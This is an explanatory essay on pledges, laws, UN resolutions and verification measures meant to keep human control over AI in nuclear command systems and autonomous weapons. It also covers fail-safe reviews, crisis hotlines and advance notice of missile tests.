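The American pledge on AI and nuclear weapons began as a minor addition to a policy document. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls proposing in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon staff found the idea odd. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". Britain and France adopted similar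 pledges the same year.

The word "terminate" is the closest any of these pledges comes to a reset. But the sentence is only a commitment to involve a person in ending nuclear use, not a guarantee that anyone could end it once missiles are in flight. Read strictly, it might even rule out an automatic circuit breaker that would stop nuclear weapons without a person's decision.

"Informing" is also ambiguous, because it could cover the software that assesses a warning. McGuire reads the restriction narrowly and thinks AI belongs throughout the warning and communications systems, as long as the president decides whether to launch. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, raises a harder case. A president might approve one strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region might then attack its targets without further approval. No American nuclear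 weapon works this way now. If one did, a person would still make the first decision, but nobody would review the strikes that followed.

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower still. It affirms human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention warning systems or conventional forces, so the drones and batteries on the invented border could fight their whole exchange without either government violating the statement. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He still counts it as a success, and McGuire notes that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

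### Section 1638

Congress put a similar principle into law a month later. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are working weapons, checks on orders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The last of these has some value as a stop, because a launch that needs someone to act does not go ahead if that person does nothing. But the section sets no minimum time for the decision, requires no means of cancelling it, and creates no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have gone further by banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

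The June 2026 presidential memorandum comes closer to requiring a stop, because it says AI systems must be controllable, but it sets no time limit for a correction.

### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the launch decision. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble expresses concern that AI could shorten the time for action and response, but the text does not require a delay or a stop. The resolution does not bind states, although it uses the word "demands".

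The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee vote the month before was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the opponents, so they presumably abstained.

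France, Britain and the United States voted against a demand that resembles their own pledges. Klare quotes an American explanation, but it concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation feared would lead towards "a global governance regime". The wording of 80/23 suggests other possible reasons for the three votes. The resolution applies to whole command systems, while the three governments' pledges apply only to critical actions. It also opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a view these governments have long resisted.

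The resolution mentions the declarations by the United States, China, France and Britain and asks other states to make similar ones. It mentions none by Russia, India or Pakistan. India also voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Pakistan has long wanted a binding treaty on such weapons. Its defence minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that, during that year's fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. The statement was a complaint about India's conventional weapons and did not commit Pakistan to anything in its own nuclear command.

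Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In November, Mexico's foreign minister said his country was leading an initiative to ensure that people always decide whether to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

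Five of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The treaty's 2026 review conference, scheduled for April and May in New York, could adopt a final document only by consensus, which the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to reach. Such a document is a political commitment rather than a new treaty obligation. It would not cover India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

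### Rules for conventional weapons

A fast loop would probably start among conventional weapons, where more states are willing to discuss rules. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

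The next round achieved less. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it ended in November with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, and that Russian opposition had weakened the commitment. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States also resisted, and that the text leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

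According to SIPRI, the states in these talks already agree that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. But a commander can be legally responsible for the western battery and still be unable to stop it before it has fired all sixteen missiles.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative, is the broadest international text that mentions switching systems off. It asks states to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article by Horowitz, but Russia, China and India have not. The first version, in February 2023, also included a pledge of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version that November left it out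 and does not mention nuclear weapons.

### Fail-safe reviews

A state can also look for weaknesses in its own systems through a fail-safe review, which examines how nuclear weapons, and the warning and command systems around them, could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct comprehensive, independent and regular reviews.

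The United States held a nuclear safety review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered another, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command networks and the warning system. The public knows the second review's mandate but very little about its findings.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues for including AI in reviews because earlier ones relied on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Commercial firms now drive AI's development, but their engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. AI can also affect several systems at once, so reviewing one piece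 of equipment at a time could miss the problem.

Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped it analyse large amounts of data. AI can do this and still be kept out of launch decisions, but officers may already depend on it for some of what they know.

A review should examine stops. Reviewers could time how long a cancelled order takes to reach submarine crews, or check whether halting an air defence battery also blinds a warning radar. Keeping the results secret would do little to reassure a rival, but publishing them in full would reveal weaknesses to an enemy. A government could at least publish the questions its reviewers asked and confirm that it had acted on the findings.

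### Can a hotline stop an exchange?

If a stop fails, leaders or commanders may have to ask the other side for a pause. During the Cuban missile crisis, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The United States and the Soviet Union then set up a hotline in 1963. It carries written messages, which take time to translate but are harder to misunderstand than speech.

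Communication between Washington and Moscow was much faster in the Six-Day War of June 1967, but still slow by the standards of automated weapons. On the first day, President Johnson replied about an hour after the first Soviet message. Five days later, the Soviet premier threatened military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson's reply took about 50 minutes. Translating the message and deciding what to say took up much of that time.

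The clearest recent case of an agreed pause came during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India's foreign secretary said that Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. on 10 May, and that the two agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. The pause was set for 85 minutes after the call, though the officers chose that time and might have managed an earlier one. Within hours each side accused the other of violations, but the ceasefire then largely held. The wait before the call mattered far more than the 85 minutes after it, because the call came on the fourth day of the fighting.

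These times are short enough for some exchanges but far too long for others. With a gain of 1.2 and a 5-minute cycle, an exchange grows to about 6 times its starting level in 50 minutes and about 22 times in 85. With a 2-second cycle, it grows a hundredfold before anyone has finished writing a message. A hotline is therefore better for extending a pause than for starting one.

A line is also useless if the other side will not answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. China had cut off several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. A government may refuse to talk as a protest, so channels can close when a crisis makes them useful.

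CATALINK addresses a different weakness, the risk that fighting or a cyberattack will break the communication lines. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit whose staff discussed AI in nuclear command at Strategic Command's 2026 symposium (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). CATALINK aims to create a resilient communications system that many countries could share, built with open-source technology that each could inspect. Such a system could carry a request for a pause after ordinary networks had failed, but it would not make anyone reply, or reply faster.

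### Warning a rival in advance

Some governments also notify each other of missile tests to prevent the misunderstanding that would make a pause necessary. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the launch and impact areas. The agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, which expired in early 2026. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

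Nobody can give advance notice of an accident, and India's agreement with Pakistan also leaves out cruise missiles, so it would not have covered the BrahMos that landed in Pakistan even if the launch had been a planned test. Notices would be more useful for routine activity that software might mistake for an attack. On the invented border, the east could announce its patrol routes, and the west could program its batteries to hold fire on a lone drone that strays from one. An attacker might disguise a drone as a stray patrol drone, but the west could limit that risk by applying the rule to only one drone at a time.

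Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. It would be modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to follow rules and signals when their ships and aircraft operated close together, and to meet regularly to review what had gone wrong. Horowitz suggests building on the existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

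The talks would be too slow to stop an exchange, but they could reduce how strongly each side reacts in the next one. After a drone loss that did not escalate, eastern officers might explain that their software treats any missile strike as an attack on the whole force. Both sides could then change their settings. But a rival could also use such an explanation to provoke or deceive the software. States might therefore disclose only that a system had misread an event and what signal would have prevented the error.

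### Turning a principle into a requirement

Many specialists now think that a promise of human control means little until governments say what it requires. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has left them so little time that they need it to keep up.

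Governments have no shared definition of human control or of the systems it would apply to. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems. In the United States, it includes the infrastructure for watching for attacks, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore promise human control of NC3 and have different systems in mind.

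An operational rule would be specific enough to test whether staff meet it, unlike "a human controls the battery". A testable version might require that an officer be able to halt all of a battery's launches within 5 seconds while leaving its radar on, and that crews practise this every month. For nuclear warning, a rule might require officers to record their own judgement from the raw sensor data before they see the AI's.

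### Could anyone check?

Checking whether a rival follows such rules would be hard, because human control depends on software, procedures and habits. An inspector may see a button that an officer must press, but cannot tell whether the officer will think before pressing it. Vaddi points out that militaries closely guard how they use AI. Militaries struggle to check even their own systems. Horowitz writes that doubts about whether AI can be fully validated are a main obstacle to its use in critical American systems.

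Suppose a military has 200 batteries and promises that all of them need human approval to fire, but five have a hidden automatic mode. If a rival inspects ten at random, it has about a 23 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five, and its inspectors would still have to find the mode.

Cryptography can help inspectors check whether software has been changed. They could approve one copy of a program and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Later, they could compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in a battery. They would need access to the battery's computer and confidence that it was reporting accurately. A matching fingerprint would show that the software was the same, but not how it would behave in a situation nobody had tested.

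Physical arrangements are easier to inspect than code. Inspectors can see that no cable connects a warning computer to the launch system, although someone could add a radio link later. States could also invite observers to watch a crew halt its weapons in a drill. The observers would learn that the stop worked that day, but they would also learn how long the weapons took to restart, which would be useful to an attacker.
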